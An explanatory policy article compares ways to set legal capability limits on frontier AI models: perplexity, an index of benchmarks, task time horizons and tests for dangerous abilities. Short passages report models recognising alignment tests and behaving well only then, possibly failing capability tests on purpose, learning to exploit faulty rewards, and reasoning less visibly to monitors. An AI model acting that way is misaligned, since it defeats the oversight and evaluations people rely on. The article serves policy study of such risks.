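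The main advantage of perplexity is that developers can measure it after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, the stage in which the model practices tasks and gets rewarded for good results. Alder could therefore stop at a limit before it had a finished system that its staff and investors were eager to use. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, criticized the proposal in a December 4 reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), but agreed that the loss can help forecast how strong a model will be.

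How much warning a capability limit gives depends on how fast log-perplexity is falling. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. OpenAI's best internal model in November scored 0.732. Getting from there to 0.70 would take about two and a half months at the recent rate and almost a year and a half at the older one.

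The recent rate may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied the accumulated research and unused compute all at once. Pachocki similarly credits mostly long-term research and investment in compute, and automation to a lesser extent, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it tested the models on a small amount of text.

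### What perplexity misses

Pachocki says one weakness of the proposal is that developers are hard to compare. Each company tests its models on different text and reports loss in different units, so the lower loss of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 (0.237, compared with 0.761 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) doesn't mean that it is the better model.

Even on the same text, the score depends on how a model divides words into tokens. Suppose Alder's model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and Birch's splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. Both have a total loss of 200, so they predict the passage equally well. But their log-perplexities differ by 0.2, almost as much as the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

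Microsoft showed that companies can avoid this problem. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies split text the same way. For companies that don't, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which would give Alder and Birch the same score. Companies would still need to test their models on the same text, and the text OpenAI uses is its private codebase.

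Another weakness is that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. There is a floor because people could always have written something else, so no model could predict text perfectly. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to mean larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. If the floor were 0.6, a fall from 0.99 to 0.89 would close about a quarter of the remaining distance, and a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would close half. Evenly spaced limits could therefore allow larger and larger jumps in capability.

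Perplexity also has no direct connection to danger, since predicting OpenAI's code harms nobody. Pachocki watches it because new abilities have emerged as it fell, but he concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. thezvi adds that perplexity and mathematical ability could improve together without one causing the other, since many things about AI improve over time. PYMNTS also reports Google DeepMind researchers' objection that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

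#### Equal scores, unequal models

Pachocki's remaining point, that perplexity leaves out progress after pretraining, is the most damaging for a limit. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimates that GPT-4 could do programming tasks that take a person four minutes, while GPT-5.2 could do tasks that take about six hours.

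Some of this gap may come from the measurement. OpenAI changed how it splits text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the published scores don't correct for it. But Kaplan found the same pattern among models released after the change. The scores on the right come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
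| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. A limit on capability needs an upper bound, and Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

Perplexity is also easy to game. According to 机器之心, Kaplan explains that a developer could change how quickly a model learns at the end of pretraining, or train it partly on a different objective. Either could worsen the model's measured perplexity without weakening the finished product. Customers don't choose products by perplexity, so the developer would lose almost nothing by scoring worse.

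Perplexity may still be a better measure than a FLOP count. Tenobrus, a METR employee quoted by thezvi, points out that much of the recent speedup seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A FLOP count misses those gains, but perplexity reflects the ones that improve pretraining.

### An index of many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, measures finished models, so it includes gains from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how it combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Epoch AI uses item response theory, a method originally developed to compare students who took different exams. It estimates a capability for each model and, for each benchmark, a difficulty and a slope that describes how sharply scores rise with capability:

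expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should get half the questions right, one at 160 should get 73 percent, and one at 170 should get 88 percent. If the difficulty were only 120, the two stronger models would get 98 and 99 percent, and the benchmark would hardly distinguish them. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so the index needs a steady supply of harder tests.

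The index is not precise enough for a strict ceiling. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent range of 142.6 to 147.3 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 145.3 to 148.5 for OpenAI's o3, so either model could be above or below a ceiling of 146. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which means the width of Gemini's range equals about four months of progress. A company near the ceiling would have good grounds to dispute its score, and it is often only a few months ahead of or behind its rivals.

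Developers also learn an ECI score later than a perplexity score. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a model needs results from at least four benchmarks to receive a score, so Alder would have to build most of its system before learning that it had exceeded the limit.

Companies can already inflate their ECI scores by training models to do well on particular benchmarks. Under a ceiling, they would want low scores instead. Kaplan argues that to get a low score, a developer would have to make a worse product or lie, and that auditors could catch a lie about the ECI more easily than a manipulated loss.

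But a developer could also get a low score for a capable model by testing it under unfavorable conditions. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on several measures when reasoning models appeared, but not on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI thinks those restrictions may explain the difference. Any legal limit would therefore have to specify the tools, number of attempts and running time used in testing, and these would need updating as companies found better ways to use their models.

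A model's score also depends on which tests the index includes. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, abstatisticalconsulting explains that Anthropic's version of the index adds the company's own benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 scores 149 on that version and 147 on the public one. Outsiders can't fully reproduce Anthropic's number without the private tests. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, which makes Claude look stronger. A company trying to stay under a capability ceiling would have reason to choose tests and configurations that make its models look weaker.

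### How long a task takes a person

METR's time horizon is easier to understand than points on an index. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, which means the model should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person that long. The model may finish much faster. METR's David Rein discusses this example in AXRP's *47* (2026).

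| Model | Release | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR can give the same tasks to every company's models, so the scores are fairly comparable. But by early 2026 it was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours. If the law had set a 24-hour ceiling, nobody could have said whether Anthropic had obeyed it. METR can add harder tasks, but it needs to know how long they take people, and that becomes expensive when the tasks take weeks.

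A 50 percent success rate is also an arbitrary safety threshold. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of completing a long cyberattack. That attack is far beyond the model's 50 percent horizon, but a criminal who can try 20 times without being caught has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

The tasks are also better defined and easier to check than most real work. A programmer's job, for example, often involves unclear goals and other people. METR's *Notes* report that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI and Google data to argue that AI agents manage much shorter tasks in real research than METR's trend suggests, and that the gap grew between June and October 2026.

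A model's time horizon may exaggerate how close it is to automating a whole research program, because that work is messier than benchmark tasks. This matters less for attacks on computer systems, where success can be as easy to check as on a benchmark task because the attacker either gets in or doesn't.

A capability test's result also depends on how much money the tester spends. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person would make the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent roughly $2,500 on each 1 percent gain in speed. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run and found horizons between $0 and $3,300. The best models were better value than people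 on a small budget but worse value on a large one. The test behind a capability limit could therefore rank agents above people at a budget of $1,000 and below them at $10,000.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

A regulator could test for particular dangers rather than general capability. For example, it could test whether a model can attack computer systems, help someone make a biological weapon or evade the systems that monitor it. These tests are the most closely tied to harm. Saturation is less of a problem because a test only needs to show whether a model is above or below the limit. Each danger could have its own limit, so the regulator wouldn't have to combine a hacking score with a biology score.

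But the tests cover only dangers that someone has thought of. Pachocki says that developers may not currently be testing for the abilities he expects at 0.68 to 0.70. A general measure could at least indicate that a model is likely to have new abilities, even if it couldn't identify them.

A low score may also mean only that the testers had too little time or poor tools, as METR suspected of its results for o3. Before accepting a low score as proof of safety, a regulator would need to know how hard the testers had tried to bring out the ability, including by training the model further. That work takes time, which a developer in a hurry wants to save.

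Models can also recognize tests. In November 2026, METR researchers used AI agents to examine 19 alignment tests, which check how a model behaves, and 36 capability tests, which check what it can do. They found that recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model that recognizes an alignment test may behave well only during the test. A model could also fail a capability test on purpose, although being able to tell the tests apart doesn't show that any model has done this.

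Kaplan's alternative to a single limit combines several measures. Developers would keep perplexity as an early warning and add an index score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators inside each company would check models that outsiders can't use. A company would find it harder to game all of these measures, but someone would still have to decide what happens when the results conflict. If stopping required every measure to cross its limit, one easily manipulated score could keep a dangerous model in use, but if any one measure were enough, an error in a single test could stop a safe model.

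### Where the competition goes

A limit on the wrong thing moves the race elsewhere, as the naval treaties moved it from battleships to cruisers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights two of Anthropic's worries about limiting pretraining: companies would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

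Suppose Alder and Birch each spend $1 billion on pretraining and $1 billion on reinforcement learning. A perplexity limit then stops them from improving their pretrained models, so each moves another $500 million into reinforcement learning. Customers still choose the better finished system. If releasing in June instead of July is still worth $400 million to Alder, it will skip the month of tests worth $200 million.

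Heavier reinforcement learning could also make the systems more dangerous. It rewards models for results, so if a task assigns rewards incorrectly, more training can teach a model to exploit the mistake. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and Kaplan links some recent alignment incidents to faulty ones.

Kaplan also offers evidence that stronger pretrained models are easier to align. Anthropic ran automated audits on four models that had gone through the same round of training after pretraining. Scores for misaligned behavior, where lower is better, fell as the pretrained models got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

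Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to notice it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better. The comparison also doesn't show what happens when the same pretrained model gets more reinforcement learning. A better experiment would audit two models with the same index score, one that reached it through stronger pretraining and one through heavier reinforcement learning.

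Stronger pretraining is also dangerous. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for monitors to read. Kaplan replies that the AI systems doing the monitoring would improve too, and considers unrestricted reinforcement learning the greater risk. If stronger pretraining is the greater risk, a perplexity limit could reduce it even while companies raced to advance reinforcement learning.

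A ceiling on an index score would cover both stages of training, but companies could still compete on whatever the index left out. If Alder and Birch both had models at the ceiling, they could try to win customers by running more copies, answering faster or charging less. That race might be safer if the main danger is what one very capable model can do alone, but it could be just as dangerous if the main danger is many agents working together on AI research.
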